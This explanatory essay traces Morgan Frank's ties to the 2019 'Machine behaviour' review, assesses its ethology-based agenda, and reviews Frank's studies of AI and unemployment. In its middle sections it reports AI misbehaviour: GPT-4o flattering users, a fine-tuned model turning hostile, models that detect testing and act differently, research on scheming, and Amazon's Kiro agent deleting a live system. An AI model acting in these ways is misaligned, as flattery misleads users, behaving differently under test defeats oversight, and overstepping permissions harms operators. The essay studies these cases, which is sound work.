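# Morgan R. Frank and the "Machine behaviour" research agenda

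## Who wrote the paper and how Frank is connected to it

*Machine behaviour*, by Iyad Rahwan, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues, is a review article published in *Nature* in April 2019. Its 23 authors work in computer science, economics, psychology, biology and several other fields. They proposed a new area of research, also called machine behaviour, that would empirically study what AI systems do alone, with each other and among people, rather than how well they perform a set task. They modelled it on ethology, the scientific study of animal behaviour, and wanted researchers to observe news-ranking algorithms, trading programs and driverless cars much as ethologists observe animals in their surroundings.

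Morgan R. Frank, who measures the effects of AI on work, is not one of the review's 23 authors. His curriculum vitae of 6 July, which covers 30 published articles and goes back to 2012, does not list the review (Frank, 2026). His name is not in the printed review's acknowledgements, and none of its 145 references is to a paper on his CV. He is connected to the review through its three lead authors. He took his doctorate in the laboratory where they worked, with Rahwan on his committee, and in February 2019 he published a study with two of them on a problem that the review also raises.

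### Frank's career and his co-authors

Frank studied mathematics at the University of Vermont. In 2014 he moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Laboratory, where he received his doctorate in 2019. Rahwan, Alex "Sandy" Pentland and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson sat on his dissertation committee. Pentland, who also co-wrote the review, then supervised him as a postdoctoral researcher. Frank was then an assistant professor at the University of Pittsburgh for five years, and since 2025 he has been an associate professor in the Department of Design and Innovation at Case Western Reserve University's Weatherhead School of Management. He mainly studies labour markets, and in 2019 he was first author of an article on AI and labour with Rahwan, Cebrian and ten others.

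Six of the review's authors share at least one paper with him.

| Author of the review | Part in the review | Work shared with Frank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iyad Rahwan | conceived and drafted it | 11 articles (2017–2024), 1 preprint |
| Manuel Cebrian | conceived and drafted it | 6 articles (2017–2022) |
| Nick Obradovich | conceived and drafted it | 1 article (2018) |
| Alex Pentland | contributed content | 5 articles (2021–2024) |
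| Isabel Kloumann | contributed content | 2 articles (2014–2015) |
| Josh Bongard | contributed content | 1 preprint |

Frank's papers with Kloumann and Bongard come from his earlier circle at Vermont. His papers with Rahwan and Cebrian are more relevant because several date from the months when those two were also writing the review. Frank plainly knew the review's originators well, but that doesn't show that he helped write it. The review's statement of contributions attributes all the work to named authors. Rahwan, Cebrian and Obradovich had the idea and wrote the draft, and the other authors added to it.

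In 2024 Frank and four colleagues published a conference paper, listed on his CV, on how people and machines cooperate in mixed traffic. Its subject fits the review's programme because it is a case of hybrid human–machine behaviour, meaning behaviour that arises when people and machines act on one another. Frank's older work on researchers and what they cite bears most directly on the review's argument.

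### The citation-graph study

In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (2019), Frank, Dashun Wang, Cebrian and Rahwan asked whether AI research and the fields that study society were keeping pace with each other. They studied the citation graph, which is the network formed by papers and the references between them, from 1950 to the time of writing. Their data came from the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of scholarly publications. They looked at both what AI researchers cite and who cites AI researchers.

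A plain count of arrows reveals little about how strongly one field draws on another, because a big field collects more references than a small one whatever anybody thinks of it. The usual remedy is to compare the references that a body of work receives with the number it would receive if authors cited in proportion to what there is to cite. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, give a simple version of such a measure. They call it the Citation Preference Ratio and devised it to compare papers by their source of funding:

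ratio = C / E, where E = T × (n / N)

Here C is the number of references to the group of papers, T is the total number of references, n is the number of papers in the group and N is the number of all papers. E is the expected number of references to the group. A ratio of 1 means that authors cite the group in proportion to its size, and a ratio below 1 means that they cite it less than that. The ratio dates from six years after Frank's study, so he did not use it to get his results, but it shows what a claim about proportion means.

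In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 papers are on AI, and social scientists make 500 references. If they cited each field in proportion to its size, 100 of these references would go to AI papers. Only 40 do, so the ratio of actual to expected references is 0.4. Some years later, half of all papers are on AI, and 80 of social scientists' 500 references go to them. That is twice as many as before, but the expected number has risen to 250, so the ratio has dropped to 0.32.

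Frank and colleagues found that early AI researchers referred strongly to philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones refer most strongly to mathematics and computer science. In *evolution of AI*, a short account of the project on his website, Rahwan adds that AI now relies less on psychology and cognitive science. Geography and art look odd in this list. AI researchers wrote few papers in the 1950s, so a handful of references can strongly affect the result, and the early part of the trend is probably less reliable than the recent part.

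They also found that other fields, including the social sciences, did not cite AI research in proportion to its growing output. They pointed out that AI researchers had come to prefer specialised conferences to journals and that companies were doing more of the research, both of which make the work harder for outsiders to follow. Social scientists cited this kind of work particularly rarely.

In *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, a summary he wrote for the Media Lab's website, Frank emphasized that company laboratories were overtaking universities as the hubs of AI research and that social scientists were less likely to cite papers by industry authors. He worried that the social consequences of AI research might "go unnoticed prior to deployment".

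### Do few citations mean neglect?

The citation counts alone do not justify that worry. As the invented example shows, social scientists could have doubled their attention to AI and still fallen behind its output. Most AI papers are also of no use to them. A sociologist who studies parole algorithms needs the algorithm's error rates and the records of who got parole, and will gain nothing from a paper on a faster way to train image classifiers. Rahwan and colleagues themselves point out that companies keep the code and data of many widely used systems secret, so often there is no AI paper to cite.

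Their reference list is decent evidence that the effects of algorithms on society were not generally neglected. People outside AI laboratories were studying them well before 2018. The list includes a 2010 economics article on how people pair off in online dating, Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of discrimination in online advertising, and a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica of software that predicts reoffending.

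Still, all three of those examples concern systems already in use, while Frank was worried about what happens before deployment. The citation gap is some evidence for that worry, because someone who never reads the technical literature will tend to hear about a new capability when it arrives as a product. So the gap better supports the narrow inference, that social scientists were poorly placed to foresee consequences, than the broad one, that they were not interested.

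More recent work makes the broad form even harder to defend. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, examined over 227 million scholarly works from 1960 to 2024, mostly through their abstracts. To identify works that use AI as a research method, they had a language model pick out the sentences on method in each abstract and label each method as AI or not. To identify works that only mention AI, they searched for 60 AI-related terms. In the social sciences and humanities, works that mention AI have persistently outnumbered works that use it. By 2024, only 2.8 per cent of the works that reported any method used AI. Castro-Torres and colleagues suggest that the surplus comes from papers that comment on AI or treat it as a problem, which would mean that social scientists have been writing about AI more than working with it.

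The surplus is a rough proxy, though. Castro-Torres and colleagues also checked the full text of articles in the journal *PLOS ONE*. They found AI methods in 11.2 per cent of those in the social sciences and humanities, against 2.4 per cent when they used abstracts alone. Some papers that seem only to mention AI may therefore use it. More importantly for Frank's question, the comparison is based on words and methods, not citations, and a scholar can write a book about AI without citing any AI research. A large social-science literature on AI could therefore exist alongside the citation gap of 2019.

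*Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in scientific discovery, supports the same conclusion. It draws on a 2025 study in which Liangping Ding, Cornelia Lawson and Philip Shapira documented the spread of generative AI through research since 2022. Growth was especially strong in the social sciences, psychology, education and the arts, where AI's effects on society are now a major subject of study. This is good evidence about the years since 2022, but it doesn't show how much attention social scientists gave AI in 2018, and Frank's findings may have been truer then than they are now.

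Later research has given more support to the other half of the 2019 study, on what AI researchers cite. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, analysed about 77,000 papers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Their index of how many different fields these papers draw on fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, the lowest value in the series. Gnewuch and colleagues studied papers from ten leading AI conferences and found that eight of the ten fields they cited most belong to computer science. Those ten fields accounted for more than 70 per cent of all references.

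AI research still draws on psychology. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Incomplete Bridge*, examined 1,006 papers on language models from leading AI venues between 2023 and 2025 and found 2,544 psychology publications among their references. That is about two and a half publications per paper, which is more than a token presence. But psychology's share of the references can't be calculated without their total number, and the count doesn't test Rahwan's remark about diminishing reliance, which was about a trend.

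Computer scientists and social scientists do publish in different places, as the conference explanation assumes. *Intersectoral Knowledge in AI and Urban Studies* (2025) covers 39,960 publications on AI in computer science, mostly in conference proceedings, and 7,904 in social science, where journals are more common. A social scientist who searches only journals will miss a great deal. But conference papers also tend to be more technical, so social scientists might pass over them because of their content rather than where they appeared, and we can't tell which from a count of venues.

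The evidence on industry is more mixed. Gnewuch and colleagues relied on the funding that papers acknowledge, which understates the true amount. They found that the industry-funded share of papers at these conferences rose from 0.6 per cent in 1998 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Industry-funded papers cite one another about two percentage points more than papers with other funding cite them, but this gap is even larger for publicly funded papers and for papers with no funding. These figures cover citation in and around AI conferences, so they do not show whether social scientists still pass over industry papers, as Frank reported in 2019.

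### The order of events

*Nature* received the review on 20 September 2018, accepted it on 14 March 2019 and put it online on 24 April. The citation study came out on 11 February 2019, so Rahwan and Cebrian, who had written both, had about a month to add a reference to it before the review was accepted. The printed reference list does not include it.

The obvious place to cite the citation study was Rahwan and colleagues' claim that the people who study the behaviour of machines are mostly the people who built them, for which they cite nothing. The study would have helped, though it does not fit exactly, because it measures who cites AI research rather than who studies AI systems. It also shares two authors with the review, so it is hardly independent support. Those two may well have carried ideas between the projects while both were under way, but neither publication records this. The dates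 give no reason to call the study the review's source.

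## What the paper proposes and how the argument holds up

Rahwan and colleagues start from the premise that algorithms already make many decisions. By 2019, algorithms ranked the news, scored people for credit, set online prices, traded shares, directed police patrols and matched couples on dating sites. Few people would dispute this premise, and algorithms make even more decisions now. The review calls any algorithm that makes decisions an AI agent, however simple.

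The argument depends more on the next premise, that people often can't predict what an agent will do from its code. A short training program can produce a model so complex that its makers cannot interpret it. Companies keep details of their systems secret, so outsiders usually see only the inputs and outputs. An agent's behaviour also depends on its surroundings, including people and other algorithms, which can change in response to the agent.

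This holds more for some algorithms than for others. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a research agenda by scholars from 16 institutions, makes an exception for systems such as robot vacuum cleaners and rule-based recommenders, whose behaviour follows from a design researchers can inspect. It reserves behavioural methods for systems like language-model agents, which can do a huge range of things and whose makers don't disclose how they trained them.

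The remaining premise concerns the training of the people who study AI. Rahwan told Quanta Magazine (2019) that he had asked why only computer scientists were studying AI algorithms. The engineers who build AI agents also do most of the research on them, but they rarely have formal training in experimental method, sampling or causal inference. Behavioural scientists more often have that training but are less able to judge whether an algorithm suits its task.

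Engineers also tend to measure performance on benchmarks, standard tests of a set task. A driverless car, for example, passes if it drives safely through rain and snow. A student of machine behaviour would also ask how aggressively it overtakes, and how it divides risk between its passengers and pedestrians.

Rahwan and colleagues conclude that AI needs an empirical field of its own, built around three methods from the behavioural sciences. In randomized experiments, researchers vary one condition at random and compare the results. In observational inference, they work out causes from existing records when they cannot run an experiment. Population statistics describe how a whole group of machines or users behaves.

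### Older work under a new name

The premises make a good case for more empirical research, but they don't show that it has to be a new field, and critics quickly pointed this out. Emanuel Moss and five colleagues replied in *Nature* in October 2019 with a letter titled "Machine behaviour is old wine in new bottles". *Machine Behavior?*, a conference panel proposal by Ekbia, Erickson and other researchers in human–computer interaction, cites the letter and describes three successive waves of method in their discipline, which has long studied people and machines together.

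The charge is largely fair. The review lists human–computer interaction, safety engineering and other disciplines whose members were already warning about unintended effects, and it cites a 1981 lecture by the computer scientist Robin Milner on "observable machine-behaviour". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, by Cooper, Moss and colleagues, traces worries about computers and accountability to a 1996 article by Helen Nissenbaum. Behaviour analysts also have a claim to the subject. *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior* (Lanovaz, 2022) proposes the study of machines as a fifth domain of behaviour analysis, a branch of psychology with its own terminology and assumptions.

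But old work can still be poorly connected, and Rahwan and colleagues mostly wanted to connect it. In a draft of November 2026, *AI Behavioral Science* still describes research on AI's behaviour as scattered over half a dozen disciplines that have different standards of evidence and exchange little. So there was a real need to connect the work, which the review has not met. It has had some institutional success, since according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1*, machine behaviour is the main focus of the Center for Humans and Machines, which Rahwan directs.

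### Tinbergen's four questions

The review's most distinctive contribution is a way of sorting explanations of machine behaviour. Rahwan and colleagues adapt it from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, who identified four questions to ask about any behaviour. For example, a bird sings as it does partly because it learned the song and partly because its ancestors evolved to sing, and a complete explanation needs both.

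| Question | What it asks about a machine | Example from the review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanism | What triggers the behaviour, and how does the machine produce it? | A driverless car's lane changes depend on its algorithms, sensors and steering |
| Development | How did the machine acquire the behaviour? | A trading program learns odd short-term strategies from the market's response to its trades |
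| Function | What does the behaviour do for somebody that keeps it in use? | Rivals copy a successful trading strategy |
| Evolution | How did the behaviour arise and spread over generations of machines? | Early choices in microprocessor design still influence computing |

Mechanism and development explain how a machine comes to do something, while function and evolution explain why machines that do it exist. According to the review, computer scientists had made much more progress on the "how" questions by 2019.

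Researchers can ask each question at three scales. The individual scale covers one machine by itself, the collective scale covers machines interacting with each other, and the hybrid scale covers machines and people together. At the individual scale, a within-machine study compares one machine's behaviour in different conditions, and a between-machine study compares different machines in the same condition.

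### A chatbot that agrees too readily

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. AI researchers call this behavior sycophancy. OpenAI published an explanation in early May, which makes the case convenient for trying out the framework.

A researcher could study the mechanism by asking a chatbot which of two essays is better. Suppose the researcher asks 100 times with a remark that the user wrote essay A, and 100 times with a remark that the user wrote essay B. If the chatbot prefers A 85 times in the first condition and 35 times in the second, changing the remark has shifted how often it prefers A by 50 percentage points. This is a within-machine study. Giving the same essays and remarks to five companies' chatbots would make it a between-machine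 study. Either version would identify a trigger, but the researcher would have to look inside the model to find out how it gets from the remark to the verdict.

OpenAI's explanation was mostly about development. Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that score well on some measure. For this update OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

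As for function, users in a small trial before the release seemed to like the new version, and companies tend to keep what users like. Rahwan and colleagues describe the same pressure on social media, where sites that don't maximize engagement may lose out to sites that do. As for evolution, developers have trained successive chatbots on people's ratings of answers, and rivals have adopted the method. That would help explain why chatbots from different companies share the habit, though one faulty update is not evidence for this explanation.

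Separating these explanations is useful in practice. OpenAI could remove the developmental cause by withdrawing the update, but its users presumably enjoyed agreement as much as before, so anyone who considered the function would expect the problem to come back.

At the collective scale, one chatbot might check another's work. If the checker agrees too readily, it will pass on mistakes, and a third system may then build on them. At the hybrid scale, people reward agreement, developers train on the rewards, and the next model agrees more. The review calls for research on such feedback loops in natural settings, where they are hardest to study because the company holds the records.

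The episode also supports the complaint about benchmarks. OpenAI's results on its standard tests were good before the release, and none of those tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no measurement of that behaviour to weigh against the good scores.

### How far the animal analogy goes

In the chatbot case, a company did the selecting. Andrew Berry, a Harvard biologist, thinks differences like this ruin the analogy. He told Gizmodo Australia that animals pass genes from parent to offspring, whereas technology spreads sideways, so a change to YouTube's recommendation algorithm reaches every user at once. He called the parallel "faux-biological" and recommended the history of science and technology as a better guide.

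Rahwan and colleagues had already made Berry's factual point. They wrote that a software update can spread one "mutation" to millions of cars instantly, that algorithms have designers with objectives, and that researchers can dissect and modify an AI system far more thoroughly than most living things. They also warned against treating machines as if they were people or animals. Berry's objection therefore corrects little, though it has some force as a question about what the biology adds.

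The framework adds a useful checklist for studying mechanism and development, both of which are easier to study in machines than in animals because researchers can open and alter machines. It adds less on function and evolution, because people design machines and can explain their choices. OpenAI, for example, could say why it had added a reward, while biologists studying a finch's beak have no designer to ask. Anne Washington, a professor of data policy, told Gizmodo Australia that a machine is not "a found object", and that researchers should ask who made it, who bought it and under what conditions it became a product. A historian or an economist could study those questions, and the answers would probably explain more about a commercial chatbot than a comparison with natural selection would.

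Josh Bongard, who co-wrote the review, would resist drawing the line so firmly. In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021), he and the biologist Michael Levin argued that the division between life and machines is breaking down, partly because engineers now build hybrids of the two. That argument is about what machines may become, and it doesn't help much with a trading program.

### An experiment with people and bots

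Nicholas Christakis, another of the review's authors, had already run an experiment of the kind proposed in the review. For *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017), Shirado and Christakis recruited 4,000 people online for 230 sessions of a colouring game, each played on a network of 20 positions. Players chose green, orange or purple and could change colour at any time, but they saw only their neighbours' colours. The group had five minutes to reach a state where no two neighbours had the same colour.

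Groups can get stuck in this game even when everyone plays sensibly. Each player may already have the colour that is rarest among their neighbours, yet a clash remains that no single sensible move will remove, so someone has to make a move that looks wrong given their neighbours' colours.

Shirado and Christakis therefore replaced three of the people with bots. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot picked the colour that caused the fewest clashes with its neighbours. Some bots always did this, while others chose at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. The researchers put the bots in the best-connected positions, the least-connected ones or random ones. Shirado and Christakis ran 20 sessions for each of the nine combinations of randomness and position, and another 30 sessions without bots.

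People alone solved 20 of their 30 games (67 per cent), with a median time of 232.4 seconds. With 10-per-cent bots in the best-connected positions, groups solved 17 of 20 (85 per cent), with a median of 103.1 seconds. These bots reduced deadlocks even between people who had no link to a bot. Fixing three positions in advance to colours from a known solution worked about as well as adding the bots.

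None of the other eight settings differed significantly from people alone, which is a reason for some caution. The successful setting had a p-value of 0.015, meaning that a difference at least that large would arise by chance 1.5 per cent of the time if the bots had no effect. Across nine independent tests, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.985⁹, or about 13 per cent. This figure is rough because the tests shared a control group. However, a single test across all the groups was significant (p = 0.024), and there were already theoretical reasons to expect a little randomness to help. In a further experiment, 340 people knew that they were playing with bots, and their groups took about as long as groups that had not been told. The effect seems more likely than not to be real, but 20 sessions are too few to estimate its size precisely.

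The experiment also shows why the exception for simple, inspectable systems is too generous. Shirado and Christakis wrote the bots' few rules themselves, but they still needed an experiment to learn that 10 per cent randomness helped a group while none or 30 per cent did not, because the result depended on how people reacted. In a follow-up, *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), they found that even one simple bot could increase cooperation by intervening in the connections between people.

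### Language models as experimental subjects

Since then researchers have turned the same methods on language models. One approach, which *AI Behavioral Science* recommends, comes from economics: let a model make choices that affect itself and a partner, then work out what it acts as if it wants. A simple version assumes that the model picks the option with the highest value of

V = w × (own payoff) + (1 − w) × (partner's payoff)

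where w is the weight on its own payoff. Suppose a model prefers $5 each to $6 for itself and $2 for its partner. The equal split is worth 5 and the other option 2 + 4w, so w must be below 0.75. If it then prefers $8 for itself and $1 for its partner to $4 each, 1 + 7w must exceed 4, so w is above 0.43. The two choices together yield a prediction: offered $10 for itself and nothing for its partner, or $3 each, the model should take the $10. If it doesn't, the formula is wrong for that model.

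Matthew Jackson, an economist and co-author of the review, used this approach with Qiaozhu Mei, Yutong Xie and Walter Yuan in 2024. They had ChatGPT play classic economic games and compared its choices with those of tens of thousands of people. ChatGPT was more generous and cooperative than most people, and acted as if it were maximizing the average of its own and its partner's payoffs, which corresponds to w = 0.5. This value summarizes ChatGPT's choices in those games, not the model's internal workings.

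A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that one number can describe a model's behaviour in every setting. They trained GPT-4o further on the narrow task of writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The retrained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none. The change did not appear when the training examples included a request for flawed code for a security class. This is a clean study of development in Tinbergen's sense, because the researchers could alter the training and leave the rest alone. *AI Behavioral Science* concludes that a model may have several modes of behaviour and that a test may capture only one.

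Testing models also raises more ordinary difficulties. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so researchers should report the spread of its answers. Small changes in wording can affect the results, and a company can replace the model between tests. Even a careful change to a prompt may alter more than the researcher intends. When Gui and Toubia told a language model that a product's price was high, it treated competitors' prices as high too, so an experiment like this can't isolate the effect of one price. Researchers can handle most of these problems by repeating tests with many wordings, recording the exact model and checking results on models whose files are public.

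Models that can detect when they are being tested pose a harder problem. *AI Behavioral Science* compares this to the way human volunteers change their behaviour to suit what they think an experimenter wants. Models may also have been trained on the published literature about the classic experiments. Repeating a test won't help if the model behaves well in every version of it, so researchers need to compare test results with records of ordinary use. The review's within-machine method allows that comparison in principle, because researchers can vary whether the model is being tested, but outsiders can rarely get the records.

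The results also need careful interpretation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Researchers who worry about dangerous AI may tend to read too much into what a model does. The paper criticizes methods and leaves open whether future models will scheme. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that familiar behavioural analogies may be unreliable guides to any non-human mind. Both papers give good reasons to involve people trained in behavioural research, as the review proposed, and to heed its warning about anthropomorphism.

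### Who answers for the machine

The most consequential objection is that calling machines actors shifts accountability from the organizations that developed them to the machines themselves. Ekbia and colleagues raised this concern about the word "behaviour" and asked whether applying it to machines was a category mistake. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) proposes treating AI as the outcome of political processes, which would direct attention to the people who made the decisions.

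Rahwan and colleagues anticipated this, writing that studying machine behaviour doesn't imply that algorithms have independent agency or moral responsibility. If a dog bites someone, the owner is responsible, but it is still useful to study how dogs behave. Their publicity was less careful. Rahwan wrote of "the rise of machines with agency" in a blog post quoted in the World Economic Forum's *To prevent the apocalypse, MIT says to study 'machine behavior'* (2019). *Machine Behaviour unveiled in Nature*, an announcement from a co-author's university, the University of Konstanz, said that AI systems should no longer be viewed as human-made objects, which is just what the critics feared.

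Air Canada has since tried the excuse. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes how the airline refused to honour its chatbot's incorrect advice to a passenger about bereavement fares and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded the passenger C$812. The dog-owner rule worked in this simple case, with one company and one victim.

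The dog analogy works less well when several people could count as the owner. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a defect, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed this to "user error" because an engineer's permissions were too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that the engineer had no way to stop the agent in time. Amazon did blame a human, but arguably the wrong one. The analogy can't settle who should be blamed, because a dog has no designer, and the review says only that "human stakeholders" are ultimately responsible.

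Still, the critics' worry applies more to how people talk about machines than to the research. The passenger's claim depended on what the chatbot had told him, and an inquiry into Kiro would have to establish what the agent did and what its training and permissions allowed. To answer Tinbergen's question about development, a researcher has to look at the people who chose the training. A researcher who stops at mechanism and reports only that the agent deleted the system leaves those people out.

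## Frank's research on AI and jobs compared with the agenda

In the review's one short paragraph on work, Rahwan and colleagues distinguished machines that make a person more efficient, as in computer-aided surgery, from machines that replace the person, as in driverless transport. They asked whether machines would mainly replace people or enhance them in the longer run, and how people and machines would come to act together as a result, but did not say how to find out.

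A month earlier, Frank, Autor and colleagues (2019) had treated the same question much more fully in *Toward understanding the impact of artificial intelligence on labor*, explaining why researchers could not yet answer it. One team of forecasters had estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of computerization, while another, using a different method, estimated that only 9 per cent was at risk. Frank and colleagues thought that coarse data on what people do at work might partly explain such disagreements.

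O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, rates "installation" as equally important to computer programmers and plumbers, who install very different things. Frank and colleagues wanted more detailed lists of skills that keep up with changes in work. They suggested using job advertisements and online CVs, and checking patents for signs of which tasks machines might soon perform.

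Researchers would need models of how machines replace some skills and complement others, as well as better data. When US banks introduced cash machines, the number of tellers went up. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers did less clerical work and more selling. Someone who knew only what a cash machine could do would probably have predicted fewer tellers. Frank and colleagues proposed mapping which skills occupations share, since this affects which jobs a displaced worker can move to. Paralegals, for instance, share many skills with human resources specialists, whose social skills are harder to automate.

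The remaining barrier was that researchers knew little about how AI interacts with wider economic forces such as migration and trade. They mostly studied whole countries, although cities differ in their exposure to automation and depend on one another for workers. Frank and colleagues recommended modelling those links. Because nobody can forecast technology well, they also wanted policymakers to plan to be resilient to surprises.

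Frank and colleagues borrowed from ecology, where researchers estimate how well an ecosystem would survive the loss of a species. They suggested that similar methods could show how well a city's labour market would survive a fall in demand for a skill. Both articles from spring 2019 use biology, but Rahwan and colleagues compared machines to animals, while Frank and colleagues compared skills to species and treated the machine as a disturbance from outside.

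### Measuring unemployment by occupation

In November 2023, Frank sent a brief to Canada's House of Commons, which was studying AI and the labour force. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Shatters Models of AI and Labor*, Frank (2023) recalled that Oxford researchers had judged creative jobs unlikely to be automated in the coming decades. Ten years later, AI was writing essays and making images. He wanted policy to rely less on such rules of thumb and more on detailed records.

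In the brief, Frank describes the effects of technology on workers from most to least common. Usually a worker's tasks change. Some workers who can't adapt quit or lose their jobs, and some of those claim unemployment benefits. Frank asked for data on every stage by occupation, including why people left their jobs. Most researchers had compared employment and wages with exposure scores, which estimate how far AI could perform or change an occupation's tasks. He thought they used employment and wages mainly because they had those figures.

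Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, supplied data for the last stage. They collected monthly records from every US state's unemployment insurance office for 2010 to 2020, which give each claimant's most recent occupation. For each occupation, state and month they calculated

unemployment risk = U / (U + E)

where U is the number of people from that occupation who receive benefits and E is the number who work in it. Suppose an occupation has 970 workers and 30 claimants, so the risk is 3 per cent. A year later it has 1,140 workers and 60 claimants. Employment has grown, but the risk has risen to 5 per cent. This does happen: in Nebraska, the employment share of computer and mathematical occupations and their unemployment risk rose together.

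Frank and colleagues then tested twelve exposure scores from earlier studies. The scores agreed poorly with each other, and none predicted much on its own.

| What the model includes | Variation in unemployment risk explained |
| --- | --- |
| Best single score | 10.7% |
| All twelve scores | 29.8% |
| Education, skills, state, year and month | 57.4% |
| Those controls and all twelve scores | 75.5% |

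They interpreted the additional 18.1 percentage points in the last row as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment. This overstates the evidence, because the claims records distinguish only about 22 broad groups of occupations, and each group's scores stay the same from month to month. With twelve scores for so few groups, a model can capture many lasting differences between groups, such as construction and office work, whatever the scores were meant to measure. Testing the model on held-out records doesn't solve this if the same occupations appear in both the training and test data.

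The title also suggests more about AI than the results support. In the full model, the largest weights went to exposure to robots and to computer use, while the score for large language models had a small negative weight. The data end before ChatGPT's release. Many policy analysts had relied on a single score, and the study is good evidence against doing that, but it provides little evidence on whether AI was putting people out of work.

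### Was ChatGPT to blame?

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), by Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, uses claims records from January 2015 to October 2025. It measures exposure mainly with a widely used score that averages ratings of an occupation's tasks. A task gets 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require software built on a language model, and 0 otherwise. Construction scores 0.069, and computer and mathematical work scores 0.741.

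Workers in occupations exposed to AI normally have a much lower unemployment risk than builders. Frank and colleagues found that this advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. After the release, the risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off, whereas it should have kept rising if AI were the main cause.

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. ChatGPT's release seemed to have a large effect when Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their analysis, but once they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to rates, the period after the release explained almost nothing more. This is a useful warning, though the test depends heavily on one steep rise in rates, and anything else that changed at about the same time could produce a similar result. Frank and colleagues mention the end of the pandemic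 hiring boom in technology, a tax change that made software developers more expensive to employ, and remote work.

"Deteriorated" also needs context, because unemployment risk was at a post-pandemic low in early 2022 and the later risk was similar to the risk before the pandemic. Conditions for exposed workers had been unusually good, and they worsened without becoming unusually bad.

Unemployment claims miss most new graduates, who often can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and compared each graduating class's share of new jobs in the most exposed tenth of occupations with its share of all new jobs:

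gap = 100 × (share of exposed jobs − share of all jobs) / share of all jobs

If the class of 2022 took 20 per cent of all first jobs in some month but only 18 per cent of the exposed ones, its gap would be −10. The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly the same path in their first two years. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse, and their shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. They also did worse in well-paid jobs, so the problem was not specific to exposed work.

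Some other results are weaker. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 at first seemed to take longer to find exposed jobs than other jobs, but this reversal disappeared when Frank and colleagues followed every class for the same length of time. They also used three million course syllabuses to estimate how much of each graduate's education covered tasks that language models could affect. Graduates with more of this education found work slightly faster after ChatGPT's release, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their skills had become worthless. However, the effect is tiny, and the syllabuses date from 2017 or earlier.

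Some results are consistent with AI having hurt exposed jobs. The extra pay associated with these jobs shrank by about 70 per cent after ChatGPT's release, and unemployment risk in computer occupations rose in a few states, including California and Washington. Frank and colleagues conclude that researchers can't use the release as a natural experiment, because exposed jobs were already in trouble. They don't conclude that AI had no effect. Microsoft, which sells AI products, partly funded Frank's work through its AI Economy Institute, but the claims records are public, so others can check the timing.

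### The dispute over young workers

The best-known opposing evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which analysed the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month up to June 2026. Brynjolfsson co-wrote the 2019 article on labour and directs the Stanford laboratory where Frank is a fellow.

They found no widespread job losses from AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations after November 2022, while it grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

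The gap comes from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving their jobs. Unemployment claims would mostly not show this, because someone who was never hired has not lost a job. Frank's claims data and the payroll data could therefore both be right. His LinkedIn data are a fairer comparison, but they end in December 2024.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also came closest to addressing the review's question about AI replacing or enhancing workers. They used Anthropic's estimates of how often people have its model Claude do a task for them and how often they use it to help them do the task themselves. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly handed tasks to Claude, by roughly 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in such use. Using Claude for help was not associated with a similar fall, and for workers over 40 it was associated with small gains.

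The 19 per cent figure has serious weaknesses. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 percentage points worse than those in the least exposed fifth, but the gap fell to 9 points once the researchers allowed for how many workers in each occupation had degrees. A national survey shows a gap of about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, which could be chance, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that estimates which allow for each company's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. They say their results are not causal estimates.

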